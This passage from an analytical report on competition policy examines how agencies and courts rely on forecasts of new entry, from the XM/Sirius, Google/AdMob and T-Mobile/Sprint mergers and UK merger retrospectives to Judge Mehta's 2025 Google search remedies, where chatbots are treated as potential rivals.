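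*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) applies similar reasoning to an agency that refuses to act. The Environmental Protection Agency had rejected a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because the science was uncertain. The Supreme Court held that uncertainty could excuse the agency only if it was profound enough to prevent a reasoned judgment about whether the gases contribute to climate change, and that a preference for waiting was not sufficient. The Court distinguished this refusal from a decision not to enforce the law against a particular firm, which judges normally do not review. It also relied on the Clean Air Act, which specified the question the agency had to answer, so the case is less useful where a statute leaves the agency free to choose its priorities. Section 10 is closer to the Clean Air Act in this respect because it sets out the findings the FCC must make.

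These rules give agencies an incentive to sound more certain than they are. An official who predicts three new rivals and gives reasons will probably win in court, while one who admits to not knowing whether rivals will come, and so prefers to wait, may lose, even though the second position is often more honest. *Prometheus* reduces the problem, since the FCC could admit in that case that its data were incomplete, but the agency still had to make a prediction.

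Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended this in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In *EarthLink*, Brown had used *Chevron* to accept the FCC's view that section 10 allowed it to weigh future benefits against present competition. A court facing that question for the first time today would have to answer it independently. The Sixth Circuit did this with another part of the Communications Act in January 2025. It rejected the FCC's latest classification of broadband and held that broadband is an information service, as the FCC itself had said in 2005.

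After *Loper Bright*, judges still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, so they do not have to make their own forecasts. A statute can still give an agency discretion, within limits that the court decides, and earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain valid precedents. If the FCC again forbore because it expected a new technology, a court would examine more closely whether the statute permits such reasoning but would probably treat the prediction itself much as Brown did.

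Brown was also reassured that the FCC could reconsider "if its predictions are not borne out". The FCC quoted this remark in the Phoenix order, but it used the failure in Omaha only as a reason to refuse relief in Phoenix. It declined to prejudge McLeodUSA's pending request to change the Omaha decision.

Courts can require an agency to review its past predictions, but they are slow to do so. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency free to base policy on predictions also has a duty to check whether the predicted benefits appear. The case concerned a preference for broadcasters who promised to manage their own stations, which the FCC had adopted in 1965. The FCC could not show that the policy worked, and the court struck it down in 1993.

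## Mergers approved because a new rival was expected, and how often such rivals arrived

American officials allowed three well-known mergers, in satellite radio, mobile advertising and mobile phone service, partly because they expected new competition. They did so even though officials can seldom undo a merger once the companies have combined. When the FCC's forecast about Omaha failed, by contrast, the agency could at least consider restoring the rules it had lifted.

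### XM and Sirius, 2008

XM and Sirius were the only satellite radio companies in the United States. Each charged $12.95 a month for national channels of music, sport and talk, which people listened to mostly in their cars. In March 2008 the Department of Justice (2008) closed its investigation of their merger without suing and published its reasons.

The department thought the two companies barely competed for most customers. A radio built for one service could not receive the other, so subscribers rarely switched. Between them, the companies also had exclusive contracts with all the major carmakers until 2012 or later. They still competed in shops, but the department believed many buyers there wanted a particular programme, such as baseball on XM or Howard Stern on Sirius, or would consider ordinary radio and MP3 players instead. It also expected the merger to cut costs substantially.

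In addition to these reasons, the department expected that wireless networks would be able to stream internet radio to mobile devices within several years. It admitted that it could not tell which technology would succeed or exactly when, but it thought consumers would probably have new alternatives by the time the carmakers' contracts expired.

The contracts had already ended most of the competition between XM and Sirius in cars, so the merger could do little harm there before 2012. That gave the new technology about four years to arrive, which made the forecast more useful than most. The forecast did not help people who bought their radios in shops, where XM and Sirius were still competing in 2008.

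Streaming arrived when expected. Pandora released an iPhone app in July 2008, the month the merger closed, and Spotify launched in the United States three years later.

The evidence is less clear on whether streaming protected subscribers from higher prices. The FCC, which also had to approve the merger, barred the merged company, Sirius XM, from raising its basic price for three years. The company kept the price at $12.95, though it added a fee for music royalties in 2009. The cap expired in July 2011, and in January 2012 the company raised the basic price by 12%, to $14.49. Yet it grew from about 19 million subscribers at the end of 2008 to about 24 million at the end of 2012.

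A company facing a close substitute would not normally raise its price by 12% and keep growing, so streaming probably restrained Sirius XM less than the department had hoped. But car sales were recovering at the time, and many new cars came with a satellite radio, which may explain some of the growth. Nobody knows what two separate companies would have charged, or whether both would have survived. Even the merged company nearly went bankrupt in early 2009.

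### Google and AdMob, 2010

In November 2009 Google agreed to buy AdMob, which placed ads in smartphone apps and on mobile websites. The FTC examined the deal for six months. Its staff recommended a challenge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antitrust regulators clear Google's purchase of AdMob* (2010), and the commissioners agreed that the purchase raised serious antitrust issues. But in May 2010 they voted 5–0 to let the $750 million deal proceed (Weintraub, *FTC unanimously approves Google-Admob deal*, 2010).

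They changed course because of Apple, which had bought Quattro Wireless, a competitor of AdMob, in January and then announced its own advertising service, iAd. The FTC called Apple "poised to become a strong competitor", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *FTC Blesses Google's Bid for AdMob Thanks to Apple's iAd*. It also argued that AdMob's past success on the iPhone was a poor guide to its future, whoever owned it. (The FTC had also pointed to new rivals when it cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick in 2007.)

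Apple's purchase of Quattro was direct evidence that it was investing. But iAd was not due to open until June, so the FTC had no evidence that any advertiser or app developer would switch to it. Even if iAd succeeded, its reach would be limited, because it would place advertisements only on Apple's own devices and app developers on Google's Android phones could not use it. The iPhone had made up only 14.4% of smartphone shipments in 2009, according to mobiForge's *FTC allows Google to purchase AdMob*.

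Apple opened iAd in July 2010 and closed its app advertising network in June 2016. Later that year it began selling advertisements in App Store search results, but other companies' apps could not earn money from these. The FTC had correctly predicted that Apple would enter, but Apple did not become the lasting rival the FTC expected. By 2016 Google had a much stronger competitor in Facebook, which had started selling advertisements on phones in 2012 and on which the FTC had not relied.

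The approval may still have been reasonable. The research firm IDC estimated that AdMob had 11% of the US market at the end of 2009 and Google 10%, according to *Apple does Google a favour; FTC clears AdMob deal*. Millennial Media had 12%, Yahoo 10% and Quattro 7%. A merger that created a company with 21% of a market only a few years old would have been hard to challenge in court. If the FTC had relied on those shares, its decision would have depended much less on what Apple did next.

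### T-Mobile, Sprint and DISH, 2019–2026

T-Mobile and Sprint were the third- and fourth-largest mobile carriers in the United States, and their merger would leave only three companies with national networks. In July 2019 the Justice Department and several states sued to stop it and settled the same day. The department tried to create a new rival through the settlement rather than wait for one to enter the market.

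The Department of Justice chose DISH, a satellite television company that had bought rights to a lot of radio spectrum but had no mobile network. According to *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019), DISH would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including Boost Mobile and 9.3 million customers, and $3.6 billion for more spectrum. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. It promised the FCC that its network would be able to serve 70% of the population by June 2023, or it would pay a penalty of up to $2.2 billion. The Department predicted that DISH would become the country's fourth nationwide carrier.

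Other states still opposed the merger and took the companies to trial in New York. In February 2020 the judge ruled for the companies. He found DISH "well positioned to become a fourth" network operator and able to replace Sprint's effect on competition. He also expected the merger to increase T-Mobile's network capacity, and doubted that Sprint would remain a strong national competitor on its own. Nine days later the economist Lawrence White (2020) objected that DISH, unlike Sprint, had no telecom customers. A second judge, Timothy Kelly in Washington, accepted the government's settlement, as he explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

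DISH did build a network, and said in June 2023 that it had met the 70% target. But it was losing customers, and Boost had only about 7 million by the end of 2024. In August 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion (EchoStar 2025). Boost would keep its own core network, the central equipment that manages calls and data, but rely on AT&T's cell sites. EchoStar described the deal as a step towards resolving FCC inquiries, so regulatory pressure as well as weak sales contributed to the retreat. EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T and SpaceX came to about $40 billion, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

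The Justice Department then asked the court to end DISH's duty to run a network. Nobody submitted a comment, according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*, and DISH was by then in bankruptcy proceedings. Kelly signed the order on 14 July 2026, according to Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026).

The settlement's deadline and large penalty applied to the wrong outcome. DISH had to cover 70% of the population, which it could do without winning a single customer from the three large carriers. If the penalty had depended on DISH's market share, the government would have had some leverage once customers started to leave, though it still could not have brought Sprint back. More than half of the money from the spectrum sales came from AT&T, one of the three companies DISH was supposed to challenge.

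The merger may have helped consumers despite the failed forecast. *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint* examines prices, investment, service quality, market shares and profits after the merger. It concludes that the data are consistent with gains for consumers, even though DISH had no plausible effect on competition. If so, the New York judge was right about the merger but wrong about DISH, and any benefit came from T-Mobile's better network. The finding also implies that the government's main safeguard in the settlement did nothing to protect competition.

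SpaceX may yet build a fourth network. In October 2026 it agreed to buy about $8 billion of spectrum for its Starlink Mobile service, but Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, notes that how or when a nationwide network will take shape is still unclear. SpaceX has also discussed buying Boost, which leases capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile, but analysts doubt that those leases would pass to SpaceX (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*). Even if SpaceX succeeds, it will have arrived more than six years after the merger, and neither the settlement nor the New York ruling relied on its entry.

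### Would a profitable merger attract a strong rival?

Economists have a more general reason to distrust the entry defence. If two firms expected their merger to attract a rival strong enough to undo its effects, they would usually have no reason to merge. *Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare* (Caradonna, Miller and Sheu, 2021) proves this for several standard models of competition.

In the model, two firms first decide whether to merge, a possible newcomer then decides whether to pay the cost of entering, and finally all the firms set their prices. The firms sell similar but not identical products. In the simplest version, when one product becomes more expensive, the customers who leave it switch to the alternatives in proportion to each one's market share.

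In this version, consumers' welfare depends on the combined appeal of everything on sale, given the prices. A merger reduces that appeal because the merged firm keeps customers who switch between its two products, and so raises both prices. If a newcomer's product restores the combined appeal exactly, each product's sales depend only on its own price. The firms' old prices were already above the most profitable price under that condition, and the merged firm charges even more, so each of its products earns less than before the merger. Returning to the old prices would not help, because the newcomer would still be taking customers.

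To see the size of the effect, take a market with four equal firms. Each has 20% of the potential customers and earns $250 million a year, and the remaining 20% of customers buy from none of them. Solving the model gives these joint profits for two of the firms:

| Situation | Joint profit per year |
|---|---|
| No merger | $500 million |
| Merger, nobody enters | about $519 million |
| Merger, and a newcomer restores consumers' welfare | about $472 million |

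The firms gain $19 million from merging if they expect no entry, and lose $28 million if they expect a newcomer of that strength. So if they go ahead, they probably do not expect one. A regulator can infer this from the merger itself, without studying the newcomer's business plan.

The merger also does little to attract the newcomer. Caradonna and colleagues calculate that in a market of this kind, it raises the newcomer's profit by only about 10%, from $79 million to $87 million on the same scale. The merger therefore changes the newcomer's decision only if its costs lie between those two figures, since it would enter anyway if they were lower and stay out regardless if they were higher.

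There are exceptions. The newcomer may sell something so different that it takes few customers from the merging firms, or the firms' managers may care more about size than profit. Most importantly, the merger may cut costs, which can make it profitable despite strong entry. Caradonna, Miller and Sheu (2025) give this possibility more attention in the later, journal version of their paper, and calculate which combinations of cost savings and new entry would leave consumers no worse off.

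The 2021 draft applies the model to T-Mobile and Sprint, assuming that DISH would be as strong a competitor as Sprint. If the merger cut costs by 2%, it could lead DISH to enter, but DISH's entry would make the merger unprofitable. If the merger cut costs by 3.8%, it would be profitable even with DISH in the market, but it would make T-Mobile such a strong competitor that entry would be less attractive to DISH. A profitable merger does not cause DISH to enter in either case.

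Judging by the model, if DISH was going to enter, the court should have assumed it would enter with or without the merger. Compared with a market that has Sprint but not DISH, a merger followed by DISH's entry raises consumers' welfare by 5%, even though T-Mobile's and Sprint's prices go up. But compared with a market that has both, the merger reduces it by 1.7% if it brings no savings.

These figures depend on a simple model that, as Caradonna and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the sale of Boost to DISH. The omission is serious because the settlement gave DISH customers and network access that it would not otherwise have had. Similar logic still applies, though, because T-Mobile accepted DISH as a condition of the government's approval and went ahead with the merger. It must have expected large savings, or a rival much weaker than Sprint.

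The same reasoning applies to forecasts about technology. Internet radio was coming whether or not XM and Sirius merged, so the theorem does not make its arrival implausible. But that also means internet radio was not a benefit of the merger, and the useful comparison is between one satellite company facing internet radio and two. New technology can make a merger less harmful by giving customers an alternative, but it replaces the competition the merger removes only if it is strong enough to make that competition unimportant.

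American judges have become more sceptical of the entry defence, the argument that new rivals will enter the market after a merger. In the 1980s and 1990s the government lost a series of merger trials because judges expected new rivals. Caradonna and colleagues cite a review of federal merger cases decided since 2000 that found the defence had become harder to use without actual, recent and successful entry. The T-Mobile ruling departed from this pattern by accepting DISH as a future rival before it had served any mobile customers.

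### How often the predicted rivals arrived

People remember the spectacular failures, so famous cases cannot show how often such forecasts succeed. The best systematic evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to publish its reasons for clearing a merger. In 2016 the CMA hired the accounting firm KPMG to check what happened after mergers that it or its two predecessors had cleared because they expected rivals to enter or expand. KPMG's *Entry and expansion in UK merger cases* (2017) covers eight of these mergers.

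| Merger and year of clearance | Expected competition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NBTY and Julian Graves, health food shops, 2009 | Small local shops could enter easily | Hardly any did |
| Cartonplast and Demes, packaging, 2010 | A named firm would enter | It stayed out, but an existing supplier expanded |
| Zipcar and Streetcar, car clubs, 2010 | New firms would enter and grow | Several entered, but most left |
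| WRI and Hostelbookers, hostel booking, 2013 | Large travel websites would expand | Booking.com and Expedia did |
| Cineworld and City Screen, cinemas, 2013 | New cinemas in Brighton and Southampton | None in Brighton; one about nine months late in Southampton |
| Ballyclare and LHD, protective clothing, 2014 | A named firm, Hunter, would expand | It bid for contracts but won none |
| CooperVision and Sauflon, contact lenses, 2014 | New competition in a niche product | It arrived on time |
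| Sheffield City Taxis and Mercury Taxis, 2015 | Uber and Gett would expand | Uber did within a year; Gett did not |

Of the eight forecasts, KPMG judged that those about taxis, hostel booking and contact lenses had come true. In a fourth market, packaging, competition came from a company other than the one the authority had named. Three others failed at least in part, and KPMG could not reach a conclusion about Hunter.

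Prices rose after all three failures. In Brighton, Cineworld's and City Screen's prices rose more than prices in similar areas. Zipcar also became more expensive, while a smaller car club cut its prices. Holland & Barrett, which NBTY owned, raised its prices for nuts, seeds and dried fruit more than Tesco did on 17 of the 21 products KPMG could compare. But KPMG did not control for everything that affects prices, such as differences in costs, so it could not say how much of the increase the mergers had caused.

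The three failed forecasts all came from in-depth (Phase II) investigations, and the other five came from short initial (Phase I) reviews. Different legal tests may explain why the longer investigations had the worse record. At Phase I, the authority must investigate further if there is a realistic prospect of harm, so it clears a merger only when the evidence that a rival will enter is compelling. At Phase II, it can clear a merger unless harm is more likely than not. If an authority cleared three mergers on forecasts that each had an even chance of being right, all three forecasts would fail one time in eight, so these failures are only weak evidence that officials were too optimistic.

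Local regulation was a main reason for the failures in cinemas and car clubs. Firms needed local councils to cooperate, for instance on planning permission, and both the authorities and some would-be entrants underestimated the difficulty. KPMG therefore advised the CMA to test potential entrants' stated plans against evidence on costs and demand. The CMA said in *Evaluations suggest ways to further improve merger review* that it would change some of its processes.

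The car clubs also show that entry alone is not enough. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, correctly predicted that new firms would enter but assumed that they could then grow. It took about four years for one operator to have more success, with an innovative product. Officials were better at predicting entry by companies from closely related markets, such as Booking.com, than entry that depended on a new kind of product. Forecasts about AI will usually involve new kinds of product, which makes them harder to get right.

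Three successes out of eight is a rate of 38%, or 50% if the unexpected packaging supplier counts. Neither figure is precise, because eight mergers is a small sample. Three successes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. KPMG chose its eight from a list of 15, preferring cases with clear predictions and good evidence, and warned that they were not representative. In some of these cases the authority had also relied on existing competitors, so a failed forecast did not necessarily make the decision wrong.

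This evidence is limited, but it is a useful starting point. The worked example of a regulator deciding whether to wait required 80% confidence that the new technology would arrive. These forecasts came true much less often than that, even though officials who had studied the market believed each one. An official who claims 80% confidence should therefore be able to name evidence that the earlier officials lacked, such as customers who have already switched.

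A second British review, carried out by the economic consultancy Lear for the CMA, examined digital mergers, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of Waze, a navigation app (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019, *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*). In these cases the authority had to predict whether the company being bought would have become a serious rival, as well as whether other rivals would appear. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA invites views on digital mergers while French shelve plans*, the review found possible gaps in the authority's analysis but no clear harm to competition, and it noted some significant benefits.

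The review does not give a success rate, and it would be hard to calculate one. Amazon, Facebook and Google made almost 300 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018, and nearly 60% of the companies they bought were no more than four years old. Once a large company has absorbed a business that young, nobody can observe what it would have become on its own. In *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* (2019), the law firm Simmons & Simmons thought the review signalled a tougher approach, with the CMA more willing to consider speculative theories of harm. Uncertainty could then count against a merger as well as for it.

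Later reviews add individual cases but not a better success rate. The International Competition Network's *MWG Report Ex post Merger Evaluation 2022* (2023) describes one authority's study of pharmacy purchases by the chain Goodlife, which the authority had approved. The authority concluded that the purchases had not harmed competition, partly because new pharmacies could enter easily, and that the range and quality of products had improved. However, it was assessing its own decisions, and it also found that doctors' prescriptions mattered more to customers than prices did, which could explain the result without any threat of entry.

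### Disruption that officials did not expect

KPMG studied only mergers that the authorities had cleared, so it could not find cases in which they intervened and new competition then made the intervention unnecessary. One such case is the attempt by Blockbuster, the largest video rental chain in the United States, to buy its closest rival, Hollywood Video. The FTC resisted, and Blockbuster gave up in March 2005. Netflix was already renting DVDs by post and began streaming films in 2007. By the end of 2010 both Blockbuster and Movie Gallery, which had bought Hollywood Video instead, had gone bankrupt.

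Technology did overwhelm the leading firms in this market, as TikTok's rise later unsettled social media, and people often cite the case as proof that the FTC worried about the wrong competitor. But a merged chain could still have charged more for several years, especially to customers without fast internet, and the chain's bankruptcy in 2010 would not have refunded anyone who overpaid in 2006. Whether the FTC was right to resist the merger depends on the harm during those years, which nobody can measure because the merger did not happen.

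The British authority had treated hostel booking as a separate market, but KPMG found some evidence that hostel websites had begun to compete with Airbnb. Uber and traditional car hire may have taken customers from car clubs, which would help to explain why the predicted growth in car clubs did not happen. If so, some of the new firms failed because competition came from a wider range of businesses than the authority had expected.

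The FCC dealt with a similar surprise more easily. When it approved the merger of AOL and Time Warner in January 2001, AOL dominated instant messaging, and the FCC feared that it would dominate video messaging too. The FCC therefore barred AOL from offering certain advanced messaging services until other companies' users could exchange messages with AOL's. Competitors such as Microsoft and Yahoo grew faster than the FCC had expected, and in August 2003 it lifted the condition at AOL's request. Because the FCC had chosen a rule it could cancel, its overly pessimistic forecast constrained AOL for only two and a half years.

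## Google search, 2025–2026: milder remedies because chatbots might compete

The Justice Department and a group of states won the first half of their case against Google in August 2024. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in two US markets, general search and the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, and half of all US queries went through defaults covered by these contracts. The court put the payments at more than $26 billion in 2021, and estimated that Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The contracts kept rivals out of the best channel for reaching users, denied them the query data they needed to improve, and discouraged investment in search. They also left Google free to raise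 advertising prices, which it often did by 5 to 15% at a time so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. Google's share of queries rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020. But Mehta accepted that Google had also built the best search engine, which made it harder for the government to argue for a breakup.

### What Mehta found about chatbots

At the 2023 trial, no witness testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. When the remedies hearing opened in April 2025, the first witness described it as one. Mehta's opinion of 2 September 2025 therefore begins its findings of fact with about 30 pages on AI.

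Many people were using chatbots by then. Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. On these figures, ChatGPT had about 70% of the total and Gemini about 8%. New firms could also catch up quickly. Google's economic expert said that Grok and DeepSeek had reached the top ten in model quality, although they might not have existed six months earlier.

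Raising money to compete with Google had become much easier. At the 2023 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called internet search the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley's investors. By 2025 investors were putting enormous sums into companies whose products answered some of the same questions as a search engine. The valuation of one such company, Perplexity, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024.

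Some of these companies had also found distributors. Apple had built ChatGPT into its devices, and Motorola had agreed to preinstall Perplexity on new phones, though the app would not be on the home screen or have a spoken command to open it.

The most influential witness was Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who reported the fall in Safari searches. He testified that none of the established search engines could seriously compete for the default position in Safari, but companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might. Apple was "actively looking at" adding an AI search option to Safari and expected to do so within a year. But he also said chatbots had to improve before they could compete with Google, and that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers.

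Mehta also found a good deal of evidence that chatbots had not yet weakened Google's hold on search. No existing rival had taken market share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market. Google had tracked whether Gemini was drawing queries away from its search engine and found no significant effect. People seldom used chatbots to shop or to reach a particular website, the purpose of nearly 12% of Google queries. Google's AI Overviews may even have strengthened its position, since queries rose after their introduction.

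Chatbots also depend on search engines. A language model has only the information in its training data, so a chatbot has to look up search results before it can answer questions about current events. This is called grounding. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its results for this purpose, and Google had refused.

Mehta was not entirely consistent about how strong the evidence was. In his findings of fact, he wrote that searches in Safari had fallen "perhaps" because of chatbots. Some 60 pages later, when he explained why the remedies should cover AI companies, he cited the same testimony but wrote that the fall was "likely" due to chatbots.

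### AI did not save Chrome

Many accounts of the ruling credit AI with saving Google from a breakup. This is wrong about Chrome, Google's web browser, which the government wanted Google to sell. AI did influence several of Mehta's other decisions, to different degrees:

| Government's request | Decision | Main reasons | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Weak causal link, poor fit with the violation, practical risks | None |
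| Possible later sale of Android | Refused | Same legal problems, no evidence on feasibility or effects | None |
| Payment ban | Refused for now | Harm to distributors and consumers | Additional reason |
| Ban on Google favouring its own products | Refused | Different from the conduct found illegal, little evidence | Additional reason |
| Decree of up to ten years | Reduced to six | Risk that a long decree would become outdated | Main reason |

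The argument for selling Chrome was that about 20% of US searches start in the browser, where Google is the default. The government's economic expert, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would shift about 7% of the market to rivals.

Mehta refused mainly because the government had not met the stricter causal test for structural remedies that the appeals court set out in *Microsoft*. He saw a strong inference that the illegal contracts had helped preserve the monopoly, but the quality of Google's product had helped too. He could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a forced sale.

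The sale was also a poor fit for the violation. The government had never alleged that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default in its own browser. More than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market. Chrome relied on Google for security, data storage and many other functions, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could reproduce them without making the browser worse. The government also had not shown that milder remedies would fail.

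None of these reasons depends on chatbots. AI may have influenced Mehta indirectly. The milder remedies would help AI companies as well as search engines, and he may have thought them more promising for that reason. But he did not say so, and the causal test would have been just as hard to meet if ChatGPT had never appeared.

Under the proposal on Android, Google's operating system for phones, Google would have had to sell Android if competition had not substantially increased after five years, unless it could show that owning Android had not contributed significantly to the problem. Mehta rejected this too, partly because even Chipty thought it "seemed to go too far".

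AI mattered more to the request to stop Google from favouring its own products, for example by making Gemini the main assistant in Chrome. Mehta objected first that he had never found such favouritism unlawful. He added that a ban would handicap Google when its rivals did the same. Meta distributes its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI offers Grok on X, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its browser.

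The forecast had its clearest effect on the length of the decree. The government asked for up to ten years and Google for three. Mehta chose five, plus one to set up the necessary procedures. He thought a ten-year decree could become outdated because AI was advancing so fast and because, for the first time in over a decade, there was "a genuine prospect" of a product that could challenge Google. But he thought three years was too short for a rival to develop, and noted that five years of European efforts to open the search market had "not moved the needle".

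### Why Google can still pay for defaults

Mehta called the reasons for banning Google's payments to distributors "sound". The payments gave distributors a strong reason to leave things as they were, and Cue did not dispute that they discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Without them, distributors would have to seek revenue from other companies.

He nevertheless refused the ban, first because of the choice it would leave distributors. They could keep Google as the default for no payment. Google would then get nearly as many queries as before and save tens of billions of dollars, which it could spend on improving its product. Or they could switch to a search engine their customers liked less. Many users would then go back to Google on their own, and the new partner would pay less because Google was no longer bidding against it.

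Either way, distributors would probably lose money. Mozilla feared that Firefox might not survive. Apple said it would develop fewer new products, and Samsung said it might have to raise prices or remove features. Several carriers said they used the money to subsidise phones.

His second reason was that consumers might face higher prices and less innovation. He also cited a study led by the economist Hunt Allcott. It estimated that making Bing the default in desktop browsers would significantly reduce Google's market share but leave consumers much worse off overall, because many people who prefer Google would never get round to switching back.

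Mehta turned to AI only after that. He thought allowing the payments was "more palatable" than it would have been when the first trial ended, because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid its competitors if they developed better products. He also thought strong competition in AI was a reason to be cautious about putting Google at a disadvantage.

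Mehta would probably have refused the ban without this argument. He described the risk to distributors and consumers as "reason enough not to proceed". When the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its final judgment on 5 December 2025, he briefly explained the refusal as a response to "anticipated harms to third parties", without mentioning AI. The forecast made him more comfortable with a decision that he had other reasons to make. It may have had more influence on his choice to refuse the ban entirely rather than compromise, for example by phasing it in, but he did not discuss that option.

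### What Google has to do

The final judgment is much stricter than what Google proposed. Its main requirements are:

- Google may not make exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI products, or make access to its other apps depend on a partner's accepting them.
- Its contracts for default placement must end after one year.
- It must give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index and some data on how people use its search engine.
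- It must supply search results and text advertisements to these competitors for up to five years while they develop their own.
- It must disclose material changes to its advertising auctions.

A technical committee helps the government enforce the judgment. Competitors must meet security standards and show each year that they still plan to compete.

The forecast about AI made several of these remedies stronger. Google argued that the decree should not cover AI products, because they were not part of the markets it had monopolised. But Mehta extended the decree to chatbots and allowed companies such as OpenAI to obtain Google's data, because chatbots could answer many of the same questions as a search engine and so threatened Google's dominance.

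When the parties drafted the judgment, Google tried again to keep the right to require phone makers that wanted Google Maps to take Gemini too. It argued that it had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft imposed similar conditions. Mehta found no evidence that Microsoft did so, and replied that the remedies were meant to help others compete, not to keep Google level with its rivals. He did narrow the decree's coverage of AI products to those for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. The government's broader definition would have covered the AI in Google Photos and Gmail.

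Competition in AI also helped Mehta answer an objection to making Google share data. Google's expert, the economist Kevin Murphy, warned that Google would innovate less if it had to share the results, and that its rivals would copy Google instead of doing their own research. Mehta took the concern seriously and reduced the amount of data Google would have to share. But he thought that competition in AI would force Google to keep investing, whatever it had to share.

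The data's benefit to rivals is harder to predict. Mehta considered the data especially important because he had refused the payment ban, so rivals would need better products to win distributors away from Google. Yet the Allcott study estimated that access to Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5% to only 24.8% and change Bing's market share by about one percentage point. That estimate covers desktop computers, where Bing is already fairly good. Mehta expected larger gains on phones and for smaller search engines, but he had no comparable estimate for them.

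### Did Mehta treat the forecasts consistently?

The decision on payments involved three forecasts. Chipty predicted that a ban could shift 31% of queries to rivals. The distributors predicted that a ban would harm them and their customers. Several witnesses predicted that AI companies would become serious competitors to Google.

Mehta rejected the first forecast as "too speculative". Chipty had assumed that distributors would replace Google to keep earning revenue, but acknowledged that some might not do so on "day one". Mehta accepted the second forecast but admitted that he could not predict "to any degree of certainty" that any of the harms would occur. The third gave him hope, although he found elsewhere in the opinion that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics".

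There is a good case that this was inconsistent. Chipty could not say how long consumers would have to wait for the benefits of a ban, and Mehta counted this against her. But nobody could say how long chatbots would take to challenge Google either. The distributors' forecast came largely from companies that receive the payments and have an obvious interest in keeping them. Mehta himself wrote in December that courts should resolve doubts about a remedy in the government's favour, so it is odd that uncertainty about both the ban's effects and chatbots worked in Google's favour.

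In Mehta's defence, he used the forecasts for different purposes. Chipty offered a precise number, which needs realistic assumptions behind it. Mehta said his criticism of her estimate was not essential to his decision, and he accepted her more general point that a ban could increase competition. The forecast about AI was vaguer, but it rested on entry and investment that had already happened. He did not use it to deny that Google's payments were harmful.

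Google argued that AI had already made search more competitive, so the court needed only to prohibit exclusive contracts. Mehta rejected this argument, replying that AI had not been enough for Bing or Neeva. He let the AI forecast influence how far the remedies should go, but did not accept it as proof that Google's monopoly was ending.

The harm to distributors is a reasonable ground for refusing the ban, but the inference from investment to "hope" is weak. Mehta had identified Google's ability to outbid everyone else for default placement as the obstacle. OpenAI's $40 billion in new capital would have covered Google's payments to distributors, at their 2021 level, for only about a year and a half, and OpenAI needed the money to build and run its models. Venture capital also has to earn a return, whereas Google pays distributors out of revenue that the default positions help to produce.

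The best evidence for Mehta's hope was that ChatGPT had barely needed those positions. It had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, though Apple only began building it into its devices that December. If chatbots can reach people through their own apps and websites, Google's payments matter less, much as Microsoft's contracts with PC makers did little to stop the smartphone. Mehta could have strengthened his argument by relying more on this growth and less on how much money investors had committed.

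### When the payment ban could return

Mehta refused the ban only "for now". He said he was prepared to revisit it, or to consider a milder version, "if competition is not substantially restored" by the other remedies. One milder version would let Google pay a company to distribute its search engine but not to make it the default. The government had not proposed this as an alternative, and Mehta had too little evidence to assess it.

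He did not define substantial restoration, set a date for a review or say what evidence he would need. The government later asked him to specify in the judgment what it would have to prove to obtain a change and how Google could respond. He declined and said he would decide "if and when the time comes". But he noted that *United Shoe* gives a court clear power to order further relief, even after a decree has expired.

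The government therefore has a right to ask but no guarantee of when a judge will decide. Mehta's caution is understandable, because in September 2025 nobody knew which measure of competition would still make sense a few years later. Google's share of general search, the obvious measure, could be misleading. If people took half their questions to chatbots and Google kept 90% of the rest, its share of search would not have changed. A useful trigger would have to be based on the number of questions people ask anywhere, or on whether Apple and other distributors had begun to choose different defaults.

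The lack of a review date is harder to defend. The threshold for waiting depends on how long it takes to learn whether a forecast is right, and Mehta could have ordered a review after, say, three years without deciding its outcome in advance. The judgment requires regular status reports on how the remedies are working, but these do not oblige anyone to reconsider the ban. The decree will run until about the start of 2032, and Mehta expected the preparations alone to take a year.

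Disputes over how the remedies should operate could make it take longer to find out whether they have restored competition. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Mehta's court that the government is demanding measures that go beyond what he had in mind.

### What chatbots have done to search

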